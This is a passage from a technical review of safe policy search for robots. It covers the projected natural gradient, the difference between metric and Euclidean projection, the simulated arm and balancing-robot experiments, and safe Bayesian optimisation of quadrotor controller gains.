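They conclude that mirror descent is more faithful to the geometry. In the two-action example, it follows the flow $\dot p = p(1-p)$ exactly, because the gradient is the same everywhere and holding it constant introduces no error. One mirror step of size 3 therefore lands on the same point as three steps of size 1. Natural gradient descent approaches the flow as its steps shrink. One step of size 1 gives 0.75 and ten steps of size 0.1 give 0.733, compared with 0.731 for the flow.

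But a more faithful update can be slower. Three natural gradient steps of size 1 take $p$ from 0.5 to 0.996, while three mirror steps reach 0.953. Someone who only wanted to reach the best policy quickly would prefer the natural gradient here, as long as the step size never exceeded 1.

The flow also has a simple convergence proof, which Wibisono and Wilson give for convex $f$. Consider the quantity

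$$E(t) = t\,\big(f(x(t)) - f(x^*)\big) + D_\psi(x^*, x(t)).$$

Along the flow, the derivative of the divergence term is $\nabla f(x)^\top(x^*-x)$, so

$$\dot E = \big[f(x) - f(x^*) + \nabla f(x)^\top(x^*-x)\big] + t\,\nabla f(x)^\top\dot x.$$

The bracket is at most zero because a convex function lies above its tangent planes, and the last term is at most zero because the flow never increases the objective. Therefore $E$ never increases, and the error at time $t$ is at most $D_\psi(x^*, x(0))/t$. In the example, the starting divergence is $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the bound at time 3 is 0.231. The actual error is 0.047.

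Mirror descent has a matching rate in discrete time if $\psi$ is strongly convex and $f$ is smooth enough for the step size. The proof does not carry over to natural gradient steps, because it uses the equation for $\nabla\psi(x(t))$, which fails when the metric is held constant during the step. Agreement as the step size goes to zero is also of limited use for safety, because a robot executes the policies that finite updates produce, and a guarantee about every one of them cannot rely on an approximation that gives 1.25 for a probability.

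### Which metrics come from a fixed potential

Both the flow argument and Raskutti and Mukherjee's theorem require the metric to be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of a convex function. With a single parameter, every metric meets this requirement, because integrating any positive function twice gives such a convex function. The two-action example is atypical because it has only one parameter and so meets the requirement automatically.

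With several parameters, Gunasekar and colleagues give a test. A smooth metric $G$ on the whole parameter space is a Hessian if and only if

$$\frac{\partial G_{ij}}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial G_{ik}}{\partial x_j} \qquad \text{for all } i, j, k.$$

The condition is necessary because, if $G$ is the Hessian of a potential, both sides are the same third derivative of that potential, taken in a different order. Conversely, if the condition holds, each row of $G$ is the gradient of some function. Since $G$ is symmetric, these functions are the components of the gradient of a single function, which is the potential. It is strictly convex because $G$ is positive definite.

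Even a simple metric can fail this condition. The paper's example is $G(x) = I + xx^\top$, which measures the length of a step along the surface of a bowl with height $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ above the point $x$. Here $G_{11} = 1 + x_1^2$ and $G_{12} = x_1x_2$. The derivatives $\partial G_{11}/\partial x_2$ and $\partial G_{12}/\partial x_1$ should be equal, but the first is 0 and the second is $x_2$.

Common robot policies also fail the test. In a single state, such a policy draws a motor command from a Gaussian with adjustable mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The Fisher information matrix is diagonal, with entries $1/\sigma^2$ for the mean and $2/\sigma^2$ for the standard deviation. The first entry changes with $\sigma$ at rate $-2/\sigma^3$. If the matrix were a Hessian, this rate would equal the rate at which the off-diagonal entry changes with $m$, which is zero. So no fixed potential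 in $m$ and $\sigma$ has this matrix as its Hessian, although Thomas and colleagues can handle this case by rebuilding their potential.

Changing coordinates sometimes makes the Fisher matrix a Hessian. It does for the same Gaussian when the parameters are $m/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, which put it in the natural form of an exponential family. Gunasekar and colleagues cite a theorem of Amari and Armstrong (2014) that suitable coordinates always exist for geometries on the plane, but not for all geometries with three or more dimensions. Policies over many states add another obstacle, because Kakade's metric averages the states' Fisher matrices with weights $d^\pi(s)$ that change with the policy. Even if each state's matrix is a Hessian, the weighted average generally is not.

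Gunasekar, Woodworth and Srebro propose to drop the potential altogether. Their generalised mirror descent computes the gradient at $x_k$, holds it fixed, and solves

$$\dot x(t) = -G(x(t))^{-1}\nabla f(x_k)$$

for a time equal to the step size, whatever the metric. If the metric is a Hessian, the result is ordinary mirror descent. If not, there are no dual coordinates, but the update still makes sense. They prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step when $f$ is smooth and strongly convex and the eigenvalues of $G$ stay between two positive constants. The proof uses only the fact that each step multiplies the gradient by a matrix with bounded eigenvalues, so it covers natural gradient descent too. It does not cover the Fisher metric of the two-action example, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

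The method needs only one gradient of the objective per step, and the rest is computation with a known geometry. That would be useful for a robot, because estimating a gradient takes trials on the hardware. But the average Fisher matrix of a policy is not known in advance. Computing it along the path requires the state frequencies of all the intermediate policies, and without a model of the robot, the algorithm would have to estimate them by running those policies or reweighting old data.

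## The projected natural gradient: adding a safe set to the update

The quadratic potentials that make natural gradient descent a form of mirror descent are finite everywhere, so they don't stop a step from leaving the safe set. Thomas and colleagues add this constraint by changing the potential again. Their method, the projected natural gradient, takes a natural gradient step and, if the result is outside the safe set, moves to the nearest point in the set, measuring distance with the same metric tensor used for the step. Using Euclidean distance would also keep the parameters in the set, but the search could then converge to a worse policy.

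### From an indicator function to a projection

Let $X$ be the safe set, here a set of parameter vectors. It must be closed, meaning that it includes its boundary, and convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The indicator function $I_X(x)$ is 0 for every $x$ in $X$ and $+\infty$ everywhere else. Added to the potential, it gives

$$\psi_k(x) = \tfrac12\, x^\top G_k x + I_X(x).$$

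Mirror descent uses the gradient of the potential, and an indicator function has no gradient at the boundary of $X$. One reviewer of the paper by Thomas and colleagues asked how anybody could differentiate a function that takes the value infinity. Convex analysis gets round this with subgradients. A vector $n$ is a subgradient of a convex function $h$ at $x$ if $h(z) \ge h(x) + n^\top(z-x)$ for every $z$, so that the plane through $h(x)$ with slope $n$ never rises above the function. For the indicator function at a point $x$ of $X$, this holds automatically when $z$ lies outside the set. For $z$ inside, it becomes

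$$n^\top (z - x) \le 0 \qquad \text{for all } z \in X.$$

The vectors $n$ that satisfy this condition form the normal cone of $X$ at $x$, written $N_X(x)$. If $x$ is in the interior of $X$, the cone contains only the zero vector. On a straight edge, it contains the nonnegative multiples of the outward perpendicular, and at a corner, it contains every direction between the outward perpendiculars of the two edges.

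The first map of mirror descent therefore takes $x_k$ to $G_k x_k + n$, where $n$ can be any vector in $N_X(x_k)$. Thomas and colleagues set $n = 0$, which is always in $N_X(x_k)$. With a nonzero $n$, the update can fail. For example, if $X = [0,1]$ and $x_k = 1$, a positive $n$ can cancel a gradient step that should move $x_k$ below 1. With $n = 0$, the gradient step gives the dual point $y = G_k x_k - \alpha_k\nabla f(x_k)$.

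The second map takes $y$ to the point of $X$ that maximises $x^\top y - \tfrac12 x^\top G_k x$. Completing the square shows where that point is:

$$x^\top y - \tfrac12 x^\top G_k x = \tfrac12\, y^\top G_k^{-1} y - \tfrac12\,(x - G_k^{-1}y)^\top G_k\,(x - G_k^{-1}y).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $x$. The maximiser is therefore the point of $X$ closest to $G_k^{-1}y$ in the current metric. Write $\Pi_X^{G}(v)$ for the metric projection of a point $v$, the $x$ in $X$ that minimises $\tfrac12(x-v)^\top G\,(x-v)$. Since $G_k^{-1}y = x_k - \alpha_k G_k^{-1}\nabla f(x_k)$, the whole update is

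$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_X^{G_k}\big(x_k - \alpha_k G_k^{-1}\nabla f(x_k)\big).$$

The paper derives this formula using an algebra of set-valued maps, in notation the same reviewer found unclear. The formula also follows from the general rule that each step of constrained mirror descent ends with a Bregman projection, because the Bregman divergence of $\tfrac12 x^\top G_k x$ is half the squared distance in the metric $G_k$.

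The formula is easier to picture in the coordinates $z = G_k^{1/2}x$, where the metric becomes the identity matrix. In these coordinates the natural gradient step is an ordinary gradient step and the metric projection is an ordinary Euclidean projection, so one update is a step of projected gradient descent. Applying the Euclidean projection in the original coordinates would mean using one metric for the step and another for the projection.

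Control engineers had a continuous-time version of the same rule. In adaptive control, a controller estimates unknown properties of the machine while running it, and a "projection operator" keeps the estimates inside a permitted set. Patil (2026), in *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*, shows that this operator is constrained steepest descent. At the boundary, the operator replaces the estimate's velocity with the closest velocity that does not point out of the set. The same matrix defines both "steepest" and "closest". If that matrix is the Fisher information, the unconstrained velocity is the natural gradient.

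### Computing the projection for a policy

For a policy with parameters $\theta$ and safe set $\Theta$, the actor-critic supplies an estimate $w_k$ of the natural gradient of expected return, and the update becomes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \Pi_\Theta^{G(\theta_k)}(\theta_k + \alpha_k w_k).$$

If the limits are linear, say $C\theta \le c$ for a matrix $C$ and a vector $c$, multiplying out the squared distance to $v = \theta_k + \alpha_k w_k$ and dropping the constant leaves

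$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12\,\theta^\top G(\theta_k)\,\theta - v^\top G(\theta_k)\,\theta \quad \text{subject to } C\theta \le c.$$

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves. When the step violates a single limit $a^\top\theta \le c$ and the correction breaks no other, the answer has a closed form:

$$\theta = v - \frac{a^\top v - c}{a^\top G^{-1}a}\; G^{-1}a.$$

The correction runs along $G^{-1}a$ instead of the perpendicular $a$, so it moves the parameters furthest in directions where the metric makes movement cheap.

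A controller with a handful of gains requires solving only a tiny optimization problem. Another reviewer asked Thomas and colleagues to discuss how much computation the projection takes and to give an example with nonlinear limits. The published paper does not discuss the computation, which grows quickly with the number of parameters because the number of entries in $G$ is the square of the number of parameters.

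The quadratic program also needs $G(\theta_k)$ itself, which some natural actor-critics never compute. Thomas and colleagues fill the gap with a running average that Bhatnagar and his co-authors had used. It starts from $G_0 = \beta I$ with a positive number $\beta$, and after every time step $t$ the algorithm sets

$$G_{t+1} = (1-\mu_t)\,G_t + \mu_t\, g_t g_t^\top, \qquad g_t = \nabla\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta_k),$$

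with $\mu_t$ a small averaging weight. Many time steps can pass between policy updates, which gives the average time to settle. The initial term keeps the estimate positive definite as long as $\mu_t$ stays below 1, but its influence fades. With $\mu_t = 0.01$, only about 0.004 per cent of it remains after 1,000 steps. If the recorded trials say almost nothing about some direction in parameter space, the estimated length of a move in that direction is then close to zero, and the projection can shift the parameters a long way along it. The safe set doesn't repair this. As Patil puts it for adaptive control, a constraint removes alternatives without creating information in directions that the experiment never probed.

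### Where the search can come to rest

Ordinary projected gradient descent has well-understood resting points, and Lemma 7.1 of Thomas and colleagues proves that the projected natural gradient has exactly the same ones. The proof needs a test for whether a point $x$ of $X$ is the metric projection of $v$. It is if no small move from $x$ towards another point $z$ of $X$ brings it closer to $v$. The squared distance changes along such a move in proportion to $-(v-x)^\top G\,(z-x)$, so the test is

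$$(v-x)^\top G\,(z-x) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } z \in X, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad G(v-x) \in N_X(x).$$

A fixed point is a point that the update leaves where it is. Putting $v = x - \alpha G^{-1}\nabla f(x)$ into the test gives

$$G\big(-\alpha G^{-1}\nabla f(x)\big) = -\alpha\nabla f(x) \in N_X(x).$$

The metric cancels, and so does the step size, because a cone contains all positive multiples of its members. This leaves $-\nabla f(x) \in N_X(x)$. With $G = I$, the calculation gives the same condition for ordinary projected gradient descent, which proves the lemma. The condition means that no direction leading into the set lowers $f$ to first order. If $f$ is convex, every point that satisfies the condition is a global minimum over $X$.

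If a program takes the natural gradient step but then projects in the Euclidean sense, nothing cancels, and the condition for a fixed point becomes

$$-G^{-1}\nabla f(x) \in N_X(x).$$

Both conditions reduce to $\nabla f(x) = 0$ inside the set, so the mismatch doesn't affect an optimum there, but on the boundary they can hold at different points.

The matching projection also preserves descent. Applying the test to $x_{k+1}$, with $z = x_k$ as the comparison point, gives

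$$\nabla f(x_k)^\top (x_{k+1} - x_k) \le -\frac{1}{\alpha_k}\,(x_{k+1}-x_k)^\top G_k\,(x_{k+1}-x_k).$$

Any nonzero update therefore moves in a direction that lowers $f$. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) proves this for the case $G = I$, where an ordinary gradient step on a policy is followed by Euclidean projection.

### An example in two variables

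Thomas and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function of two variables,

$$f(x) = x^\top A x + b^\top x, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} -0.2 \\ -0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which they minimise over the triangle $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_2 \ge 0$, $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. The gradient is $(2x_1 - 0.2,\ 0.02x_2 - 0.1)$, so without the limits the minimum would be at $(0.1, 5)$, far outside. On the sloping edge, where $x_2 = 1 - x_1$, the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is $2.02x_1 - 0.12$. The constrained optimum is therefore $x^* = (0.0594, 0.9406)$. The downhill direction there is $(0.0812, 0.0812)$, perpendicular to the edge, as the condition for a fixed point requires.

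Take $G = A$ as the metric. (The paper calls $A$ the Hessian of $f$. The Hessian is $2A$, but the factor of 2 only rescales the step size.) The natural gradient direction at $x^*$ is

$$-A^{-1}\nabla f(x^*) = (0.0812,\ 8.1188),$$

which points straight at the unconstrained minimum. A step of size 0.1 leads to $(0.0675, 1.7525)$, whose coordinates exceed the limit on their sum by 0.82. The metric projection removes the excess along $A^{-1}(1,1)^\top = (1, 100)^\top$. It subtracts $0.82/101 = 0.0081$ from the first coordinate and a hundred times as much from the second, which leads back to $x^*$. The Euclidean projection would subtract 0.41 from each, but that makes $x_1$ negative, and the nearest point of the triangle is the corner $(0, 1)$.

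| Update from the optimum, step size 0.1 | After the step | After projection | Value of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, Euclidean projection | (0.068, 0.949) | (0.059, 0.941) | −0.0936 |
| Natural step, metric projection | (0.068, 1.752) | (0.059, 0.941) | −0.0936 |
| Natural step, Euclidean projection | (0.068, 1.752) | (0, 1) | −0.0900 |

The mismatched method never leaves the corner again, because a natural step of size $\alpha$ from there leads to $(0.2\alpha,\ 1 + 8\alpha)$, and the closest point of the triangle in Euclidean distance is the corner for every positive $\alpha$. A smaller step size would only have delayed reaching the corner, since on the sloping edge the natural step always raises $x_2$ by more than $x_1$, and the Euclidean projection then moves the point towards $(0,1)$. With the metric projection, a step of size 0.1 from the corner leads to $(0.012, 0.988)$,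 and each further step covers another fifth of the remaining distance to the optimum.

The example proves that the mismatch can move the resting point, but the loss is small. The values −0.0900 and −0.0936 differ by only 0.0036, while the worst point of the triangle, $(1, 0)$, has the value 0.8. The paper's stronger claim, that Euclidean projection can be "arbitrarily bad", depends on a different set. If only the segment from $x^*$ to the corner were permitted, $f$ would keep increasing from one end to the other, and the mismatched method would settle on the worst permitted point.

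The example also shows how much the result of Euclidean projection depends on units. Suppose an engineer records the second setting as $z_2 = x_2/10$ but leaves the machine, the limits and the step unchanged. The metric becomes the identity matrix, so Euclidean projection in the new units is the same as metric projection and returns the optimum.

### The same problem in Newton's method

Optimisation researchers knew about the mismatch three decades earlier from work on Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian. Bertsekas (1982), in *Projected Newton Methods for Optimization Problems with Simple Constraints*, considered problems in which every variable must be non-negative, so Euclidean projection just replaces negative numbers with zero. He pointed out that multiplying the gradient by an arbitrary positive definite matrix and then projecting in this way may leave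 no step size that lowers the objective.

Suppose two gains must be non-negative, the first is already 0, the gradient is $(1, 0.5)$ and the scaling matrix is

$$G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The scaled gradient is $(0.55, -0.4)$, so a step of size $\alpha$ lowers the first gain by $0.55\alpha$ and raises the second by $0.4\alpha$. Enforcing the lower limit cancels the first change but leaves the second. Since $f$ increases with the second gain, $f$ rises by $0.2\alpha$ to first order. The full step would have lowered $f$ only because of the change that the projection removed. The metric projection also corrects the second gain, leaving it $0.095\alpha$ below its value before the step, so $f$ falls.

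Bertsekas repaired the method by changing the matrix and keeping the easy projection. His Proposition 1 shows that a small enough step lowers $f$ if the matrix is diagonal with respect to the variables that are at zero and have a positive derivative, meaning that it doesn't mix any of them with another variable. The matrix above doesn't meet this condition. If the whole matrix is diagonal and each limit applies to a single variable, Euclidean and metric projection are identical. The mismatch in the triangle arises because the limit $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ involves both variables. A mismatch can still occur when the safe set is a list of separate ranges, because the Fisher matrix of a policy usually has nonzero entries off the diagonal.

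Projecting in the matching metric is older still. Schmidt, Kim and Sra, in *Projected Newton-type Methods in Machine Learning*, trace it to Levitin and Polyak in 1966. These methods approximate $f$ near $x_k$ by a quadratic function with matrix $H_k$ and minimise the approximation over the permitted set. This is equivalent to a scaled step followed by a projection in the metric $H_k$. The update of Thomas and colleagues has the same form, with the Fisher matrix in place of $H_k$. They also justified the rule without requiring the metric to approximate the curvature of $f$, and applied it to natural actor-critics. Bertsekas avoided the matching projection because it required too much computation. He wrote that solving the quadratic program by the pivoting methods of the time was "unthinkable" for some large control problems, and he tested his alternative on problems with up to 10,000 variables.

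### What the lemma leaves unproved

The projected natural gradient can have the right fixed points and still never reach them. In the triangle, if it starts at $(0, 1)$ with a step size of 1, it alternates forever between the permitted points $(0, 1)$ and $(0.119, 0.881)$, jumping over the optimum each time.

If $G$ is constant, the method is ordinary projected gradient descent in rescaled coordinates, so its convergence theorems apply, including the one for convex $f$ with suitably shrinking steps. If $G$ changes from step to step, the coordinates change too, and the theorems no longer apply directly. Schmidt and colleagues report convergence to a stationary point for changing matrices whose eigenvalues stay between two positive constants, provided a line search checks at every step that $f$ has fallen by enough. On a robot, checking $f$ means running the candidate policy. The candidates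 all lie in the safe set, but the extra trials take time and give only noisy estimates of $f$.

Lemma 7.1 does not address two further difficulties in policy search. First, expected return is rarely concave, so a fixed point may be a poor local optimum or not an optimum at all. Second, the gradients are noisy estimates, and the projection cuts off errors in only one direction at a boundary, so the noise there does not average out. Suppose the optimum is at the upper end of $[0,1]$, and noise makes the step from there $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability. The projection cancels the $+0.1$ step, so the average new point is 0.95. Shrinking the steps reduces this effect but again requires a convergence proof.

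Such proofs now exist for related methods. Sun, Fatkhullin and He (2025), in *Natural Gradient VI*, study variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, here a Gaussian, to a complicated one. They take noisy natural gradient steps, project onto a bounded set of means and variances, and prove convergence to a stationary point at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, although the objective is not convex. In their problem the natural gradient is mirror descent with one fixed potential, and their projection uses the Bregman divergence of that potential, whereas the projected natural actor-critic has no such fixed potential.

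A result by Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, is closer to policy search. One of their algorithms also takes a preconditioned gradient step and then projects in the metric of that step. For policies that are linear in a set of features, they prove that after $n$ updates the return falls short of that of any fixed policy in the class by at most a constant divided by $n$. The proof assumes that the advantages are known exactly and that the features can represent them without error. They project onto the set of all parameters that define valid probability distributions, and their metric comes from the features rather than the Fisher matrix. Neither result covers a projected natural actor-critic that learns from sampled trials.

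### What keeps the policy in the safe set

The safety guarantee does not depend on this convergence theory, because a projection onto $X$ always returns a point in $X$, regardless of the metric or the step. Euclidean projection gives the same guarantee, and so does halving each step until the result is in $X$, if the starting point is inside $X$.

The equivalence between natural gradient and mirror descent determines which policy in the safe set the search reaches, and hence how much performance an engineer gives up by staying in the set. Mahadevan and colleagues overstate its role when they present it as the key technical result that makes learning safe for complex robots.

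Projection itself has an advantage over primal-dual methods, the other common way to handle constraints, which add a penalty to the objective and raise its weight while the limits are violated. Patil notes that primal-dual methods may violate the limits while they are still adjusting the weight, whereas projection enforces the limits at every instant. This matters for a robot that learns on its own hardware, because it runs its early and probably worst policies during that adjustment.

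Someone must specify the safe set before training, and the guarantee holds only if every policy in the set is safe. One reviewer doubted how easily engineers could describe such a set for more complex systems, and Thomas and colleagues did not address this in their reply. Later methods such as PCPO estimate the set from trials, so errors in the estimate can let an unsafe policy through. The set must also be closed, but the region of stable gains typically is not, because a controller exactly on the edge of stability no longer settles. An engineer therefore has to shrink the region slightly. A margin is advisable in any case, because the projection puts the policy exactly on the boundary whenever a step leaves the set, and a small error in the engineer's model does the most harm there.

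Convexity matters less for safety than for the quality of the result. A closed set that is not convex still has a nearest point, so projection keeps the parameters inside it. However, there may be several nearest points, and the proof of Lemma 7.1 fails. If the stable region is not convex, an engineer can choose a convex piece of it and exclude the policies outside that piece.

An inaccurate metric also changes where the search ends. If the projection uses an estimate $\hat G$ while the step follows the true natural gradient, the condition for a fixed point becomes

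$$-\hat G\, G^{-1}\nabla f(x) \in N_X(x).$$

Euclidean projection amounts to using $\hat G = I$, and smaller errors in $\hat G$ have similar but smaller effects. In the triangle, if the second diagonal entry is estimated as 0.02 instead of 0.01, the resting point moves from $(0.059, 0.941)$ to $(0.020, 0.980)$, about two thirds of the way to the corner. An error that multiplies the whole matrix by a constant does no harm because it doesn't change the nearest point.

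The step itself should follow the natural gradient on average. Thomas and colleagues warn that many natural actor-critics, including the episodic method of Peters and Schaal, follow biased estimates of this gradient, and that the projection may not be compatible with them. The usual form of NAC-Sarsa is also biased, so their experiments used a corrected version that Thomas had recently derived.

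## The 2013 experiments: a simulated arm and a balancing robot

Thomas and colleagues tested the projected natural actor-critic in two simulations, using the corrected NAC-Sarsa both times. The first was a paralysed arm, whose best controller lay outside the safe set, so staying inside it reduced performance. The second was a balancing robot. Its best controller was within the safe set, and the limits affected only which controllers the algorithm tried while learning.

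### The stimulated arm

Functional electrical stimulation moves a paralysed limb by activating its muscles through probes under the skin. A controller sets how strongly to stimulate each muscle. Arms differ in length, mass, strength and fatigue, so controller gains that suit one person may not suit another. Engineers had tuned one proportional-derivative (PD) controller (a PID controller without the accumulated-error term) on a simulated ideal arm, but had to retune it by hand for a person with spastic biceps. Earlier work had shown that policy search could adapt a controller to an individual arm within a few hundred two-second reaches, but some stimulation patterns can dislocate the arm.

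The study used the Dynamic Arm Simulator 1, a detailed biomechanical model with two joints and six muscles. In each two-second episode, the arm started in a random state and had to reach a random stationary target. The controller received the two joint angles, their velocities and the two target angles, and set six stimulation levels between 0 and 1. The reward penalised high stimulation and errors in the joint angles. The policy parameters were the PD gains, and Gaussian noise provided exploration.

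The simulator does not model dislocation, so Thomas and colleagues capped the sum of the absolute values of certain pairs of gains, choosing the caps to limit the forces on the upper-arm bone. A cap $|\theta_1| + |\theta_2| \le c$ is equivalent to four linear inequalities, $\pm\theta_1 \pm\theta_2 \le c$, so the metric projection is still a quadratic program. Each inequality involves two gains, like the sloping edge of the triangle, so the two projections can differ.

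The simulated-arm experiment compared unconstrained NAC-Sarsa with versions that used metric projection and Euclidean projection. Each algorithm ran ten times for a million episodes, far longer than it needed to converge, because the aim was to compare final performance rather than learning speed. (A million reaches on a real arm would take 23 days without a pause.) The unconstrained algorithm had the highest average return over the last 250,000 episodes, followed by metric projection and then Euclidean projection.

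The unconstrained algorithm performed best, but its policy was dangerous. It reached the targets quickly and with little total muscle force, as the reward encouraged, but it could cause large, brief spikes of force in the muscles around the shoulder. The reward didn't penalise the spikes themselves, so more training would not have removed them.

The gap between the two projections is the more informative result because it shows that the mismatch from the triangle example also lowers return in a noisy policy search, where expected return need not be concave. Thomas and colleagues suspect that metric projection came close to the best policy in the safe set, but they had no independent estimate of that optimum.

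The study is weaker as evidence about safety. Both projected algorithms obeyed the caps by construction, and the simulator did not model dislocation, so it cannot show whether the caps would protect a shoulder. The paper describes the force spikes of the unconstrained policy but gives no peak forces for the projected ones. The caps apply only to the gains, so the exploration noise could still cause sudden changes in stimulation.

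### The balancing robot

The uBot-5 is a mobile robot with 11 degrees of freedom from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It often uses its arms during experiments, and a controller has to keep its body upright while it does. Thomas and colleagues used a PD controller whose only inputs were the body's angle and its rate of change, which left two gains to learn. They trained it in what they call a crude simulation, with random upper-body movements. The objective combined energy use with the mean deviation from vertical.

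The researchers conservatively estimated the region of stable gains, within which the robot should never fall. Training lasted 100 episodes of 20 seconds each, and a fall ended the episode with a large penalty. They repeated the training 20 times.

Without projection, the gains often left the region and the robot fell. In the one run for which the paper plots each gain, the robot fell in four episodes, and the penalties quickly drove the gains back into the region. With projection, the robot never fell. If that result covers all 20 repetitions, the robot went 2,000 episodes without a fall. If the episodes are treated as independent, the average fall rate in the simulation is below about 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

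Both algorithms ended with gains inside the region, so comparing only the final controllers would not have shown the difference in safety. The penalty for falling aligned the reward with the safety requirement, but the unconstrained algorithm could learn this only from the robot's falls. Thomas and colleagues consider such penalties impractical when a single failure is unacceptable.

The robot study did not include Euclidean projection, which would have enforced the same safe set. Its results therefore support using a safe set, but only the arm results support the metric projection.

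### The reviewers' criticisms

Reviewers of the paper by Thomas and colleagues preferred the derivation to the experiments. One called the experimental section "somewhat weak" and asked for more complex systems, and another found the evaluation limited. A third noted that the paper omitted the step sizes and some details of both tasks, which makes the studies hard to reproduce.

The 2014 monograph by Mahadevan and colleagues repeats both studies without new experiments, so its claims about complex robots are based on a simulation with two gains. One reviewer had asked for nonlinear limits. Trust-region methods such as PCPO later handled these by replacing them with linear approximations at every update, which loses the exact guarantee.

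One reviewer also wondered how the method would compare with simply rejecting dangerous actions and drawing new ones. This requires a test for dangerous actions in every state, which limits on gains do not. It also changes the policy. If $Z(s,\theta)$ is the probability that a single draw in state $s$ is acceptable, redrawing until one is acceptable produces

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s,\theta)}{Z(s,\theta)}, \qquad \nabla\log\tilde\pi = \nabla\log\pi - \nabla\log Z.$$

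An actor-critic that omits the last term follows a biased gradient. However, redrawing would also catch dangerous commands that come from the exploration noise.

In a related method from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), a known conservative policy takes over instead of a new draw. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the conservative policy acts from the next step on. If the total reaches the limit, the conservative policy acts immediately. This method screens individual actions, but it does not supply the comparison the reviewer wanted.

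### Where a safe region can come from

If engineers have a model of the machine, they can calculate the safe set. Consider a body balancing upright, with $\varphi$ its angle from vertical and $u$ the controller's correction. For small angles, $\ddot\varphi = a\varphi + u$, where the positive number $a$ measures how fast the body topples. With the PD rule $u = -k_p\varphi - k_d\dot\varphi$ this becomes

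$$\ddot\varphi + k_d\dot\varphi + (k_p - a)\varphi = 0,$$

and the angle dies away exactly when $k_d > 0$ and $k_p > a$. If $a$ can vary between 8 and 12 as the robot picks things up, an engineer can require $k_p > 12$, which gives a conservative region with straight edges.

Adding the accumulated error, with gain $k_i$, changes the shape of the region. The conditions for stability are then $k_d > 0$, $k_i > 0$ and

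$$k_d\,(k_p - a) > k_i.$$

With $a = 10$, the gains $(k_p, k_i, k_d) = (11, 0.9, 1)$ and $(13, 8.9, 3)$ are both stable, but their average, $(12, 4.9, 2)$, is unstable because $2 \times 2 < 4.9$. So even a simple PID controller can have a stable region that is not convex. If $k_i$ is fixed, the stable region is convex and has a curved edge.

A model can also be wrong about friction, delays or motor strength. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) therefore combines a stability calculation with a detector that stops a trial once the motion starts to diverge. The detector limits the damage from bad gains but acts only after the robot has started using them.

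When there is no accurate model, an expert can set the limits by judgement instead of calculating them, as in the arm study. The limits then need a wide margin, which excludes good controllers along with bad ones, and the algorithm does not check whether the limits are right. One reviewer suggested using demonstrations instead and keeping the actions within a "tunnel" around the demonstrated ones.

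### Learning the region on a real quadrotor

The region can also come from experiments on the machine itself, if at least one safe controller is available to start from. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) did this in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, using a modified version of SafeOpt, an algorithm Sui and colleagues introduced the same year. SafeOpt is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of performance from a few trials and uses it to choose the next one.

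The model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After $n-1$ trials, it gives every setting $a$ of the gains a predicted performance $\mu_{n-1}(a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{n-1}(a)$, which is small near settings already tried and grows further away. The algorithm treats as safe the settings whose pessimistic prediction stays above a floor $J_{\min}$:

$$S_n = \{a : \mu_{n-1}(a) - \beta_n\sigma_{n-1}(a) \ge J_{\min}\}.$$

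Within $S_n$, the algorithm considers settings that might be the best and settings that might enlarge $S_n$ if the trial went well. It tries the one with the widest uncertainty interval, then updates the model. The safe set in this method is thus an estimate that usually grows during training, and the algorithm picks settings directly from it, with no gradient or projection.

The quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways within five seconds. The researchers tuned two gains, one multiplying the position error and the other the velocity. The output went to an onboard controller whose workings they did not know. They used a grid of 10,000 gain combinations, with each gain ranging from −0.6 to 0.1, and deliberately included some that would certainly crash the drone. The search started at $(-0.4, -0.4)$. There the drone flew stably but poorly, and lowering the gains further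 made it unstable.

In 30 trials, totalling two and a half minutes of measured flight, the algorithm found a controller with a smooth, fast response. It tried no gains below the floor. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have begun with $(0.1, 0.1)$, where the model was most uncertain and the controller is unstable.

A controller counts as safe here if its score is high enough, on the reasoning that an unstable drone tracks its target badly. The minimum safe score has to be below the initial controller's score, or the algorithm could never certify nearby controllers as safe. (The paper's formula puts it slightly above, presumably by mistake.) The following year, the same researchers separated safety from performance in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which allows several safety functions $g_i$ that must all stay non-negative. They proved that, with high probability,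 all the settings the algorithm tries satisfy these constraints.

### How far to trust a learned region

That theorem requires the confidence factor $\beta_n$ to be large enough for the pessimistic prediction to hold at all settings and in all trials simultaneously. A standard choice is

$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{n-1} + 1 + \log(1/\delta)\big)},$$

where $R$ bounds the noise, $\gamma_{n-1}$ measures how much information $n-1$ trials can provide, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. The difficult term is $B$, an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, which is a number that measures how rough the function is relative to the Gaussian process's assumptions. The quadrotor experiment used $\beta_n = 2$ instead, so the theorem did not cover it.

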